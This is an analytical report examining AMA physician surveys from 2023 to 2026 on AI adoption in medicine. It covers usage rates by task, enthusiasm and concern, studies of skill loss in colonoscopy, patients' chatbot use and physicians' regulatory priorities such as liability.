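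The AMA's 2023 figure of 1.1 tasks must be an average over all respondents, including those who don't use AI. If 14% of physicians use AI for one task and 13% for another, those two tasks add 0.27 to the average. The rates for all 15 tasks add up to 114%, or 1.14 tasks per respondent, which rounds to 1.1.

The AMA has published 2026 rates for only seven of the 17 tasks, and they add up to 179%. The average of 2.3 tasks therefore can't be for just the 72% of physicians who named a use, because all 17 rates would then total only about 166% (2.3 × 72%), and rounding can't explain the difference. It is also very unlikely to be an average over the 81% in the headline figure. That would leave only about 7% for the other ten tasks combined, or 16% with the most favorable rounding, and eight of those ten totaled 46% in 2023.

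Dividing each average by the share of physicians with a named use gives the number of tasks per AI user:

- 2023: 1.14 / 0.38 ≈ 3.0
- 2026: 2.3 / 0.72 ≈ 3.2

The typical user therefore reported about three tasks in both years. The published figures are rounded, so the true number could be anywhere from 2.8 to 3.1 in 2023 and from 3.1 to 3.3 in 2026. Tasks per user may have grown by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly a fifth.

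The 2026 survey added two tasks to its list, so even a small increase in the number of tasks each physician reports is doubtful. The rates for the ten tasks without published figures must total about 51%, or roughly 5% each. If the two added tasks each had a rate of 5%, removing them would lower the average to 2.2 tasks among all physicians and about 3.1 among AI users.

The growth in the overall average came mostly from new users. If users had still averaged 3.0 tasks each, the rise in the share of physicians naming at least one use, from 38% to 72%, would alone have accounted for 1.0 of the roughly 1.2-task increase. Even with the least favorable rounding, new users account for about 70% of the increase.

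Physicians who already used AI in 2023 may still have added tasks, while newcomers started with only one or two. For instance, if the original 38% had moved up to four tasks each and the newcomers averaged 2.3, the overall result would be the same. The AMA would have to follow the same physicians over time to know whether this happened, and nothing in its reports suggests that it did.

Over two and a half years, most of the growth was in the seven tasks in the table. Their combined percentages rose from 68% in 2023 to 179% in 2026. The combined percentages for the other tasks went from 46% across eight tasks to about 51% across ten, though the 51% could be off by 8 or 9 points because of rounding. These other tasks include automation of insurance pre-authorization, prediction of patients' health risks, triage, analysis of data from wearable devices and prediction of staffing needs. A few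 of them may have grown a good deal while others shrank.

### Enthusiasm for particular tasks

Physicians' enthusiasm in 2023 was a poor guide to what they took up next. The AMA asked them which of the 15 tasks they were enthusiastic about, and research summaries came only fifth:

| Task | Enthusiastic, 2023 | Using, 2023 | Using, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit documentation | 54% | 13% | 28% |
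| Insurance pre-authorization | 48% | 7% | Not published |
| Discharge instructions and care plans | 43% | 14% | 30% |
| Chart summaries | 42% | 8% | 28% |
| Research summaries | 40% | 6% | 39% |
| Translation | 39% | 11% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 38% | 11% | 17% |
| Draft replies to patients | 34% | 5% | 19% |

The share of physicians using AI for research summaries in 2026 almost equals the share who were enthusiastic about that use in 2023. For visit documentation, the share using it is only about half the share who were enthusiastic, which again suggests that limited access held documentation back more than lack of interest did. The AMA reports that 57% to 58% of physicians were enthusiastic in 2026 about tools that only 28% used. These are presumably tools for visit documentation and chart summaries, the only two of the seven tasks with a 28% rate. If so, enthusiasm rose from 2023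 by about 15 points for chart summaries and by 3 or 4 for visit documentation.

Pre-authorization and visit documentation had the widest gaps between enthusiasm and use in 2023, at 41 percentage points each. Interest in pre-authorization tools seems to have lasted, since Doximity found that 82% of physicians were interested in AI for insurance correspondence. AI can already draft the letters, but automating the whole request presumably also requires connections to the patient's record and the insurer, which few physicians can arrange themselves.

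### How plans compared with later use

The AMA has also asked physicians when they expect to start using AI for each task, but the published percentages don't describe all respondents. In 2026, it asked only those who rated the task 3, 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of relevance to their practice.

The 2023 survey apparently also skipped the timing question for physicians who considered a task irrelevant, though the report gives the full 1,081 respondents as the base. In that survey, 53% of physicians called surgical simulations and guidance not very or not at all relevant, but only 12% of the answers on timing were "no plans to incorporate", and 76% gave a date within ten years. Those numbers make sense only if most of that 53% were not asked about timing.

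The 2023 plans turned out to be far too optimistic:

| Task | Expected in 2023 to start within a year (of those asked) | Actual rise by November 2024 (of all respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Draft replies to patients | 37% | 4 points |
| Chart summaries | 33% | 4 points |
| Translation | 33% | 3 points |
| Research summaries | 30% | 7 points |
| Discharge instructions and care plans | 29% | 6 points |
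| Visit documentation | 27% | 8 points |
| Assistive diagnosis | 27% | 1 point |

The two columns show percentages of different groups, but that explains only a small part of the gap. If the AMA used the same relevance filter as in 2026, it asked between 70% and 86% of respondents about each of these tasks, and the plans would correspond to 20% to 27% of all physicians. Use actually rose by 1 to 8 percentage points, even though physicians had 15 months instead of 12. In its 2023 report, the AMA singled out translation and draft replies as the tasks closest to adoption. Both then grew by less than visit documentation, which had one of the lowest shares of physicians planning to start.

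Summarizing research is the only task for which physicians' AI use has since passed the level implied by their 2023 plans. In the AMA's 2023 survey, about 83% of physicians rated research summaries as at least moderately relevant. If the AMA asked only those physicians about timing, the 30% who expected to start using AI for the task within a year would equal about 25% of all respondents. Adding the 6% who already did so gives an implied level of 31%.

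Actual use rose from 13% in November 2024 to 39% by early 2026, so physicians reached the implied level late, and OpenEvidence probably helped a lot. By the same calculation, use for the other six tasks in the table was still below the implied levels in 2026.

In 2026, expected use by the end of the year was high for every leading task. These figures include both current users and physicians who expected to start during the year. The last column is a rough conversion to all physicians that assumes each task was as relevant in 2026 as in 2023.

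| Task | Using in early 2026 | Using or expecting to by end of 2026 (of those asked) | Rough share of all physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research summaries | 39% | 70% | 58% |
| Discharge instructions and care plans | 30% | 65% | 53% |
| Chart summaries | 28% | 64% | 53% |
| Visit documentation | 28% | 61% | 52% |
| Translation | 18% | 57% | 47% |
| Draft replies to patients | 19% | 50% | 35% |
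| Assistive diagnosis | 17% | 45% | 34% |

Pre-authorization followed at 43% of those asked, then prediction of health risks at 41% and patient-facing health recommendations at 40%. The AMA reports the same base of 1,040 respondents for all ten tasks, although the number of physicians who found each task relevant must have varied.

Judging by how the 2023 plans turned out, these expectations are better as a measure of interest than as a forecast. The expectation for translation looks especially unlikely to be met, because reported use would have to rise by about 29 points within a year, after rising by 7 in the previous two and a half years. Chart summaries and visit documentation are more likely to reach the expected levels, because health systems can turn them on for many doctors at once.

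### Chatbots and personal use

In 2026, the AMA also asked physicians how often they use any AI system outside work. Of those surveyed, 35% answered daily, 29% several times a week, 13% about once a week, 12% about once a month and 12% never. In total, 77% use AI outside work at least weekly, slightly more than the 72% who named a use for AI in their practice.

The closest question in the 2023 survey was much narrower. The AMA asked whether physicians currently used ChatGPT, Bard (Google's chatbot at the time) or another commercial language model in their personal day-to-day activities. Seven percent said they often did, 25% said they occasionally did, 6% had tried one and didn't intend to use it again, and 62% did not use them at all.

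The 32% of doctors who used a chatbot in 2023 are not comparable with the 88% who used AI at least monthly in 2026, because the questions were too different. The 2026 wording explicitly included AI-assisted internet search, customer service chatbots and image generators. A doctor who had never opened ChatGPT but read AI-written answers above search results, or used an airline's chatbot to request a refund, could count as a user in 2026 but would have answered "not at all" in 2023.

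Personal use very probably grew a lot, since even daily use in 2026 was slightly more common than any continuing use of chatbots in 2023. It is impossible to tell how much of the growth came from chatbots and how much from the broader wording. The AMA wrote that physicians' professional adoption of AI "mirrors" their personal use, but it has not published figures on whether the same physicians use AI for both.

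## Enthusiasm, expected benefits and concerns

Physicians' use of AI grew much more than their enthusiasm for it between the last two surveys, in November 2024 and early 2026. The share of physicians reporting a named use of AI rose by 24 percentage points. The share who felt more excited than concerned rose by 2 points, which is too little to distinguish from no change. The share who saw AI as an advantage in caring for patients rose by 7 points.

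### The two overall questions

The AMA asked physicians two general questions in each survey. The first was how much of an advantage "tools using AI give to your ability to care for your patients", with five answers ranging from a definite advantage to a definite disadvantage. The published figure combines "definite" and "some" advantage. The second was whether "the potential increased use of AI in your professional life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

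| Answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives an advantage in caring for patients | 65% | 69% | 76% |
| More excited than concerned | 30% | 35% | 37% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 41% | 40% | 40% |
| More concerned than excited | 29% | 25% | About 23% |

In 2026, 1,692 physicians answered the first question and 1,689 the second. The AMA did not print the last 2026 figure in the table, so the 23% is 100% minus the other two answers.

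The published numbers conflict in a few places. The AMA's February 2025 report gives 68% as the share of physicians who saw an advantage in AI in 2024 (28% definite and 40% some), while the 2026 report gives 69%. Adding two rounded numbers can easily lose a point, so 69% is probably closer. The summary page of the 2025 report also gives 63% for the 2023 advantage figure and 36% for the physicians who were more excited in 2024, but these figures are 65% and 35% elsewhere. The 65% looks right, because the original 2023 report has 22% seeing a definite advantage and 43% some.

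These slips are small, but one of them affects whether the early rise in perceived advantage looks real. A rise to 68% would be outside sampling error if it started from 63%, but not if it started from 65%.

The table below gives each change in percentage points with its 95% margin of error, using the figures in the first table.

| Share of physicians | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2026 | 2023 to 2026 |
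|---|---|---|---|
| See an advantage | +4 ± 3.9 | +7 ± 3.3 | +11 ± 3.5 |
| More excited than concerned | +5 ± 3.9 | +2 ± 3.6 | +7 ± 3.6 |
| More concerned than excited | −4 ± 3.7 | −2 ± 3.2 | −6 ± 3.4 |

Over the whole period, physicians clearly became more positive about AI on both questions. The changes from 2023 to 2024 are all borderline, especially because the published percentages are rounded. After 2024, only the rise in perceived advantage is clear. Fierce Healthcare reported that both confidence and excitement had grown "year to year". The published percentages did rise, but the last two excitement figures are not enough to establish an increase between those surveys.

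From 2023 to 2024, the increase in perceived advantage came entirely from physicians who saw a definite advantage. Their share rose from 22% to 28%, with a margin of error of less than 4 points on the increase, while the share who saw some advantage fell from 43% to 40%. The AMA has not published this split for 2026, so the rise to 76% could reflect many more physicians seeing a definite advantage, or mostly physicians moving from seeing no difference to seeing some advantage.

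### Why use grew faster than excitement

Many physicians use AI without being more excited than concerned about it. In 2026, about 625 respondents were more excited than concerned, and 966 named a use for AI. If all 625 were users, that would still leave 341 users, or 35%, who were not more excited than concerned. The same calculation gives a minimum of 21% of users in 2023 and 27% in 2024. The true shares must be higher, since some of the excited physicians surely don't use AI yet.

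Some of these unexcited users probably have AI because their employer turned it on. Others may find it useful without looking forward to more of it.

The wording of the advantage and excitement questions may also matter. In 2023, 65% of physicians saw an advantage in AI but only 38% named a use, so at least 27% of the sample were judging tools they did not report using. By 2026 those shares were 76% and 72%, and many more physicians could answer from experience. The excitement question is about an increase in the use of AI, and by 2026 more physicians were already using it. A doctor who likes having AI write visit notes could see a definite advantage in it and still feel uneasy about using it more.

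The excitement question also measures the balance between hope and worry, not the strength of either. A physician who becomes both more hopeful and more worried stays in the middle group, which has made up about 40% of respondents in every survey. The published results are therefore consistent with hope and worry having grown together after 2024.

Partial responses could have hidden some growth in excitement, since only the 2026 figure includes people who later quit the survey. If about 530 people quit and 30% of them were mainly excited about AI, the share among those who finished would be about 40%, a rise of 5 points since 2024 instead of 2. But the same adjustment would presumably raise the advantage figure too, so it does little to explain why the two measures diverged.

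Chance may explain part of that divergence. Perceived advantage rose 5 points more than excitement, and the margin of error on that difference is nearly 5 points if answers to the two questions were unrelated. The margin is somewhat smaller if physicians who see an advantage also tend to be more excited, which seems likely. Chance can't explain the much wider gap between excitement and named use.

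The results count against a general backlash. If closer contact with AI had put off many physicians, the share who were mainly concerned should have grown, but it went from 25% to about 23%. These net figures would not show physicians who turned against AI if as many others became more favorable. The AMA could test most of the other explanations by comparing excitement among physicians who do and don't name a use of AI, but it has not published that comparison.

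### Where physicians expect AI to help

In each wave, the AMA also asked how helpful or harmful physicians expect AI to be for particular aspects of their work. The 2023 list had 20 factors. The 2026 report charts ten, rated by 1,603 physicians. These are the shares who expected AI to be somewhat or very helpful for five of them:

| Factor | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work efficiency | 69% | 75% | 78% |
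| Diagnostic ability | 72% | 72% | 74% |
| Cognitive overload | 41% | 48% | 64% |
| Patient-physician relationship | 34% | 44% | 38% |
| Patient privacy | 15% | 15% | 13% |

Physicians' expectations that AI would help with diagnosis were already high in 2023 and have not measurably changed. Expectations for work efficiency have since overtaken them, mostly through a 6-point rise between 2023 and 2024. The 3-point rise from 2024 to 2026 is within sampling error.

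Physicians' views changed the most on cognitive overload, the strain of having more information than one can take in. The share who called AI helpful for it (presumably meaning that AI would reduce it) rose 16 points between the 2024 and 2026 surveys, with a margin of error of less than 4 points. Overload ranked 13th of the 20 factors in 2023 and third of the ten charted in 2026. The AMA's 2023 report gives the 2023 share as 41% and its 2025 report gives it as 40%, a difference too small to matter here.

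Doctors became much more hopeful about AI's effect on overload as their use of it to summarize research and patients' charts grew rapidly after 2024. Both uses spare them some reading. The timing doesn't show that these tools caused the change, because no ratings have been published separately for physicians who use them and those who don't. Still, such a large change would be odd if no doctors had felt some relief themselves.

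The share of physicians who expected AI to worsen stress and burnout also fell, from 25% in 2023 to 13% in 2026. In a separate 2026 question on how AI could affect wellbeing and burnout, 73% of the 1,262 physicians who answered selected less administrative work through automation, and 70% selected handing over some clinical tasks.

That question is about what AI could do, and physicians have felt smaller benefits so far. In a Doximity survey, 88% of physicians thought AI can help reduce burnout and improve job satisfaction, while 44% of those already using it said it had made a difference. Three-quarters of users said it had reduced their administrative burden, so easing the paperwork doesn't always seem to make doctors feel much better.

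The share of physicians who expect AI to help clinical outcomes has probably risen less than the share who see an advantage in AI for patient care, which rose by 11 points. In 2023, 61% expected AI to help clinical outcomes. The AMA did not print the 2026 percentage, but its chart appears to list factors from most to least helpful, and clinical outcomes come just below cognitive overload, which is at 64%. If so, the figure for outcomes rose by about 3 points at most.

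Many of the physicians who came to see an advantage in AI may therefore have been thinking of easier work rather than healthier patients. This is consistent with Doximity's results. Asked what excited them most about AI, 69% of physicians selected a lighter administrative workload and 41% selected better patient care and outcomes.

### The patient-physician relationship

Among these five factors, only the patient-physician relationship had a clear fall in expected benefit after 2024. The share of physicians expecting AI to help it rose from 34% in 2023 to 44% in 2024, then fell to 38% in 2026. The margin of error on that 6-point drop is just under 4 points. With ten factors, one or two changes may reach statistical significance by chance, but a drop this large would still be unlikely.

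In its 2026 report, the AMA wrote that the rating "still skews net positive" and did not mention the fall. The skew is slight, with 38% expecting help and 34% expecting harm according to Fierce Healthcare, and the margin of error on that 4-point difference is about 4 points. The balance is still better than in 2023, when more physicians expected harm (39%) than help (34%).

AI could plausibly raise or lower this rating. It might help if it frees doctors to look at the patient instead of the screen. In Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), 61% of doctors said generative AI was making it possible to spend more time on patient care, though Wolters Kluwer sells information tools to clinicians and so has a stake in that answer. AI might hurt the rating because more patients now arrive with a chatbot's opinion, and some physicians may expect AI to come between them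 and their patients. The 2024 figure may also have been unusually high, and three readings are too few to show whether the underlying trend has reversed.

A change in who responded is a less convincing explanation. If the partial respondents in 2026 had been more pessimistic about AI in general, their answers should also have lowered the ratings for efficiency and overload, but both rose.

### Privacy

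Physicians are most pessimistic about AI's effect on patient privacy, and their views have hardly changed. In both 2023 and 2026, 41% expected AI to harm privacy. The share expecting it to help went from 15% to 13%, a change within sampling error. The share expecting harm is more informative, since it isn't obvious how AI would improve privacy.

Privacy was the only one of the ten factors on the AMA's 2026 chart that more physicians expected AI to harm than to help. The chart leaves out several factors from the 2023 survey, including patient safety and health equity. In 2023, more physicians expected AI to help these two than to harm them, though 21% expected it to harm patient safety.

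In 2026, 42% of responding physicians were somewhat or very concerned about patient privacy with AI tools that their own institution provides or sponsors, compared with 71% for other tools. The question was new that year, so there is no trend, and the report does not give the number of physicians who answered it.

The 29-point gap matters because doctors can adopt search tools such as OpenEvidence on their own. They can use these tools without revealing anything about a patient, for instance by asking which antibiotic the guidelines recommend, but some also type in details of a case. Either physicians are using outside tools mostly for low-risk questions, or many are using tools that worry them. Data on concern among users of each kind of tool would help settle this, but the published results don't include it.

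Physicians' use of AI has doubled since 2023, but their fears about privacy have not eased. Those fears do not seem to have limited use much, although many physicians say assurances about data would make them more willing to adopt AI tools.

The published results don't separately report the concerns of the 40% of physicians who are equally excited and concerned about AI. The AMA's press release described this group as "citing" privacy and the patient-physician relationship as top concerns, and O'Reilly repeated this. But those concerns come from the separate question about helpful and harmful effects, which physicians answered regardless of their overall feelings.

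The top concerns in a survey also depend on which options it offers. Accuracy was the most common concern in Doximity's survey, but it is not among the AMA's factors, although physicians who distrust AI's answers could express some of that distrust under diagnostic ability or patient safety.

### Loss of skills

The 2026 survey was the first to ask how concerned physicians are that AI will lead to a loss of skills. They rated their concern from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very) for themselves, their colleagues, and current medical students and residents. The AMA's chart gives these results for 1,163 physicians:

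| Loss of skills in | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students and residents | 24% | 46% | 70% |
| Colleagues | 21% | 19% | 40% |
| Themselves | 16% | 12% | 28% |

The differences in this table may partly reflect the common habit of thinking that a problem affects other people more. Physicians were more worried about their colleagues than about themselves, even though most of those colleagues are trained physicians too. But it also makes sense to worry more about trainees, because an experienced doctor who relies on AI may lose a skill, while a student may never learn it. Early-career physicians were also more concerned about their own skills than late-career physicians were.

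The most quoted result from this question is that 88% of physicians are very, somewhat or mildly concerned about skill loss. This figure seems to count everyone who gave a rating of at least 3 for any of the three groups. About 85% gave at least a 3 for trainees but only about half did so for themselves, so the 88% mostly reflects concern about trainees.

Reports of other surveys have blurred the same distinction. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, a *Nature* article from June 2026, reported that 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about "losing their skills". The same percentages appear in Wolters Kluwer's survey, where the question was "How concerned are you about deskilling?" and 68% of patients also said they were concerned. Patients almost certainly did not mean their own clinical skills, so the 77% probably reflects concern about the profession, which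 would put it fairly close to the 70% who worry about trainees.

About 31% of the 2026 sample did not answer the skills question. If these physicians were less favorable to AI than those who answered, worry about skills in the full sample would be somewhat higher. It could also be lower if physicians with strong fears about AI were more likely to finish the survey.

### Studies that measured skill loss

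Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviewed a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four centers in Poland that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. Doctors then examined some patients with AI and others without it, depending on the date. The study compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

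Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average. If the drop reflects a real loss of skill, they lost it quickly.

There are reasons to doubt that it does. Doctors were not randomly assigned to gain or lose access to AI, so detection may have fallen over those months for other reasons. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the scope, which is when they inspect the bowel, and that a faster withdrawal could lower detection. Doctors might have withdrawn it faster if they were busier that winter.

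The patients also differed between the two periods. One difference makes the result look stronger, because men made up a larger share of patients after the software arrived and doctors found adenomas in men more often, which should have raised the detection rate. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

Any harm to patients is harder to see. The average number of advanced adenomas (the growths most likely to become cancer) per examination barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063. Doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but they show no sign of it.

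Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four databases up to August 2026 for studies of how AI affects doctors' diagnostic work. Only the Polish study provided direct evidence that doctors had become less skilled at working without AI. Sánchez calls this evidence an early signal that does not establish that the loss is lasting or that it occurs in other specialties. Yuichi Mori, a researcher on the Polish study, told Scientific American that more studies are needed.

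A longer study in Japan found no such decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, followed colonoscopies from January 2021 to December 2023 at a hospital that had installed detection software in half its examination rooms. The hospital spread patients evenly between rooms with and without the software. The researchers matched similar patients and compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 without it. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had high detection rates before the hospital installed the software kept improving, and those who had low rates showed no significant change.

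The Japanese study was larger and ran for years rather than months, which makes it the better guide to long-term effects. But it took place in a single hospital and had no group of doctors without any exposure to AI. High-performing doctors might have improved even more without the software. The two studies are compatible. Doctors may lose some attentiveness in the first months with AI and regain it later, or constantly switching between the two kinds of room may keep them in practice.

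*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a 2026 letter in *Endoscopy*, draws a more worrying conclusion from the Japanese data. Doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often in the rooms without AI, where the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with tiny, trivial growths. That would be a problem with how people work with AI, not a loss of skill without it. However, in 22 randomized trials with more than 19,000 patients, cited by Zhou, doctors found advanced growths slightly more often with AI (12.7%) than without it (11.5%).

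Neither colonoscopy study tests the fear about trainees that most physicians expressed in the survey. The Polish doctors were experienced, and Okumura and colleagues excluded examinations by novices. More relevant evidence on learners comes from outside medicine. Scientific American describes a randomized trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards about what they had learned, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. One coding task is very different from a medical residency, but the result is consistent with physicians' concern about trainees.

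Inexperience also seems to make doctors more likely to follow bad advice from AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, far more than a system in clinical use would get wrong, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary practice. The difference between the groups is more useful and gives some support to the view that trainees are at greater risk from AI.

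The evidence so far gives physicians reason to worry about skill loss, but nobody has shown how common or lasting it is. The colonoscopy results also come from a narrow visual task. Far more physicians in the AMA's survey use AI to summarize research or write notes than to help with diagnosis, and little is known about how those first two uses affect a doctor's skills.

### Patients' own use of AI

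The 2026 survey also asked for the first time about patients who use AI for health questions. Of the 1,180 physicians who answered this part, 70% said that patients' use of general-purpose chatbots for health information or decisions is positive or has no impact.

Their views depended on the task:

| What patients use AI for | Never want | Never or rarely want | Sometimes or definitely want |
|---|---|---|---|
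| Medications and side effects | 9% | 17% | 68% |
| General health questions | 8% | 15% | 64% |
| Personalized health questions | 14% | 24% | 55% |
| Reviewing notes from the last visit | 10% | 22% | 50% |
| Interpreting lab results | 21% | 37% | 43% |
| Interpreting new symptoms before a visit | 21% | 35% | 40% |
| Second opinions on diagnosis or treatment | 22% | 40% | 37% |
| Interpreting radiology reports and images | 25% | 46% | 31% |
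| Interpreting pathology results | 26% | 49% | 31% |

The remaining physicians had no strong feelings. They made up between 15% and 28% of respondents, depending on the task.

The AMA's summary overstated the opposition by saying that nearly half of physicians would "never" want patients to use AI to interpret radiology or pathology results. Only about a quarter chose "never", while nearly half chose either "never" or "rarely". The AMA's press release went further and said that nearly half "strongly oppose" this use, and O'Reilly used almost the same words. AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* (2026), from a radiology news site, correctly reported that 46% and 49% would never or rarely want it.

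The press release also said that most physicians are wary of patients using AI for tasks that require clinical judgment, but no task in the table had a majority against it. More physicians were in favor than against for lab results and new symptoms, both of which surely take judgment. It would be fairer to say that physicians are divided on these tasks and lean against AI for scans and pathology.

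Physicians also suspect that patients use AI more than they admit. In the AMA's survey, 30% thought most of their patients were probably using it, but only 8% said most of their patients had told them so. Another 29% said no patient had ever mentioned it. The 30% figure is based on physicians' guesses, so its difference from the 8% is weak evidence of how much use goes unmentioned.

Wolters Kluwer found more openness than these numbers suggest. In its survey, 60% of doctors and nurses said patients frequently or very frequently bring AI-generated information to appointments, and 42% of patients said they do so themselves. Part of the difference comes from the questions, since a doctor who sees 20 patients a day could see such information daily and call that frequent even if most patients never bring any.

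Many US adults are also unsure whether AI plays a part in their health care and want to know if it does, according to a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults (Pew Research Center, 2026).

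## What physicians say they need before using more AI

The share of physicians naming a use for AI nearly doubled between 2023 and 2026, but what they said they needed from an AI tool hardly changed. Assurances about privacy and safety remained near the top of the list, with other doctors' use of the tool still at the bottom.

### Conditions for adoption

The AMA asked physicians how important various attributes are "in facilitating the adoption of tools using AI into your practice". They rated 18 attributes in 2023 and 21 in 2026, on a scale from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (very important). The table gives the share who answered 4 or 5.

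| Attribute of the tool | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The practice and the records vendor assure data privacy | 87% | 86% |
| The physician is not liable for the AI's errors | 87% | Not published |
| Standard malpractice insurance covers it | 86% | Not published |
| A trusted entity has validated its safety and efficacy | 84% | 88% |
| It works well with the electronic health record | 84% | Not published |
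| It is at least as good as traditional care | 82% | Not published |
| The physician feels that bias has been addressed | 68% | Not published |
| Leaders in the practice or specialty recommend it | 49% | 48% |
| Other physicians they know use it | 46% | 44% |

The AMA printed only four of the 21 ratings for 2026. Three had moved by 1 or 2 percentage points since 2023, which is within sampling error. The rating for validated safety rose by 4 points, with a margin of error of just under 3. But the AMA had added "and monitored over time" to the description, so some of the rise may come from physicians who care about the monitoring.

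The AMA also named three other top requirements in 2026: malpractice cover, integration with electronic health records and a designated channel for feedback when something goes wrong. It called safety and privacy the top two, so none of these three can have scored above 86%. Malpractice cover scored 86% in 2023 and integration 84%, so neither can have gained much. The feedback channel was not on the 2023 list.

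These ratings make it hard to tell what holds physicians back. Respondents could call an attribute important without giving anything up, and a majority did so for 16 of the 18 attributes in 2023 and 19 of the 21 in 2026. An attribute that starts at 87% also has little room to rise.

Physicians don't treat all of these conditions as strict requirements. In 2026, 72% named a use for AI and 86% rated privacy assurances as important. If the physicians who answered the two questions were alike, at least 58% did both (72% plus 86%, minus 100%). Some of them will have received the assurances from their employer, while others may have used AI without them. The AMA could separate these groups by asking physicians which conditions their current tools meet, but it has published no such result.

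### Colleagues and evidence

The low rating for colleagues' use is a little surprising, since 37% of physicians in 2023 said they usually adopt new technologies when their peers do. People may underestimate how much they follow others or be reluctant to admit it on a survey.

Physicians may care more about how well an AI tool worked in a colleague's practice than about whether the colleague uses it. In the 2023 survey, 78% said it would help to know that a tool had proved useful and effective in similar practices, which ranked among the top three of 15 kinds of information about a tool. In 2026, 24% chose access to experts or to practices that had succeeded with AI as one of the two most helpful resources.

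The most popular resource in both years was clinical evidence, chosen by 35% in 2023 and 33% in 2026. The AMA then asked what type of evidence physicians look for. Apparently only those who had chosen clinical evidence were asked, because the 378 people who answered in 2023 are exactly 35% of the sample. That year, 57% of them chose peer-reviewed literature, 55% chose US clinical trials and only 7% chose a colleague's referral. By 2026 the share choosing trials had fallen to 40%. This 15-point drop is probably real, since its margin of error is about 7 points, but the AMA published only the top three answers for 2026, so it isn't clear what physicians chose instead.

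### Regulatory priorities

Physicians' apparent change of mind about regulation in the AMA's surveys comes from rankings of two different lists. In 2024, 47% of physicians ranked more oversight of AI-enabled medical devices first among five actions that would increase their trust in AI. In 2026, "clear liability frameworks" topped a list of seven, with 31% of first-place rankings.

Liability was not on the 2024 list. A physician who cared most about liability and second most about device oversight would have ranked device oversight first in 2024 and liability first in 2026 without changing their views. At least one other option was also new in 2026, since the list grew by two.

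These are the average ranks that 1,419 physicians gave in 2026:

| Regulatory action | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Clear liability frameworks | 3.0 |
| Monitoring of products after they reach the market, including reports of harm and audits | 3.4 |
| More oversight of AI-enabled medical devices | 3.6 |
| More oversight of AI tools that are not medical devices | 4.1 |
| Rules on insurers' use of AI to judge medical necessity | 4.4 |
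| Rules on patients' consent to the use of AI | 4.7 |
| Rules on telling patients about the use of AI | 4.8 |

Liability ranked first among the seven actions, with an average rank of 3.0. Each physician numbered the actions from 1 (most important) to 7, and the AMA averaged the numbers for each action. Random ranking would have given each action an average of about 4, so liability had a clear lead, but physicians were far from unanimous.

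The 31% of first places helps show how opinion was spread. For the overall average to be 3.0, the other 69% must have given liability an average rank of about 3.9:

(3.0 − 0.31 × 1) / 0.69 ≈ 3.9

Liability was therefore the top priority for nearly a third of physicians and a middling one, on average, for the rest.

The leading action's drop from 47% to 31% is also smaller than it looks, because the list grew from five actions in 2024 to seven in 2026. An even split would have given each action 20% of first-place rankings in 2024 and 14% in 2026. The leader had about 2.4 times an even share in 2024 and 2.2 times in 2026.

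The AMA has not published the share of physicians who ranked device oversight first in 2026. Even that share would be hard to compare with the 47%, because some physicians who ranked liability first would have chosen device oversight if liability had not been an option. With the full rankings, the AMA could make a much fairer comparison by removing the new options from each physician's answer and recounting the first choices.

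### An old concern

The 2023 survey suggests that physicians' concern about liability isn't new. Not being liable for an AI model's errors tied with privacy as the highest-rated attribute, at 87%, followed by malpractice coverage at 86%. Malpractice coverage pays when a physician loses a case, whereas a physician who isn't liable should win it.

The AMA was already working on the issue when it published that survey. In its November 2023 principles, quoted by Medical Economics, it promised to advocate for limits on physicians' liability when they use AI. In comments on the federal government's 2025 AI plan, the AMA wrote that liability concerns "create hesitation around adoption".

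Fear of lawsuits may have slowed adoption or steered doctors toward safer tasks, but the surveys offer only weak evidence of this. The share of physicians naming at least one use of AI rose by 34 percentage points between 2023 and 2026, without the liability protection they had asked for. Diagnosis, where a mistake could easily lead to a claim, had one of the smallest increases in reported use, though there are several other explanations.

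The 2026 option referred to a "clear" liability framework, which could be one that clearly makes the physician responsible. Most physicians presumably had something more favorable in mind, as the 2023 rating suggests, but the 2026 ranking alone doesn't show that they want legal immunity.

### Influence over technology decisions

Physicians had less say over their practice's technology in 2024 than in 2023. The question covers all technology decisions, not only those about AI.

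| Influence on technology decisions | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All or most of it, or shared with others | 48% | 35% |
| The practice considers their opinion | 32% | 36% |
| None | 20% | 29% |

The 9-point rise in the share of physicians with no influence has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points. The 35% is what remains after subtracting the other two answers.

A change in the sample could explain part of the shift, because only the 2024 survey included physicians who were neither owners nor employees of a practice. But if the share with no influence had stayed at 20% among owners and employees, about 90% of the 152 other physicians would have needed to have no influence for the overall share to reach 29%. It seems more likely that at least some owners or employees lost influence too.

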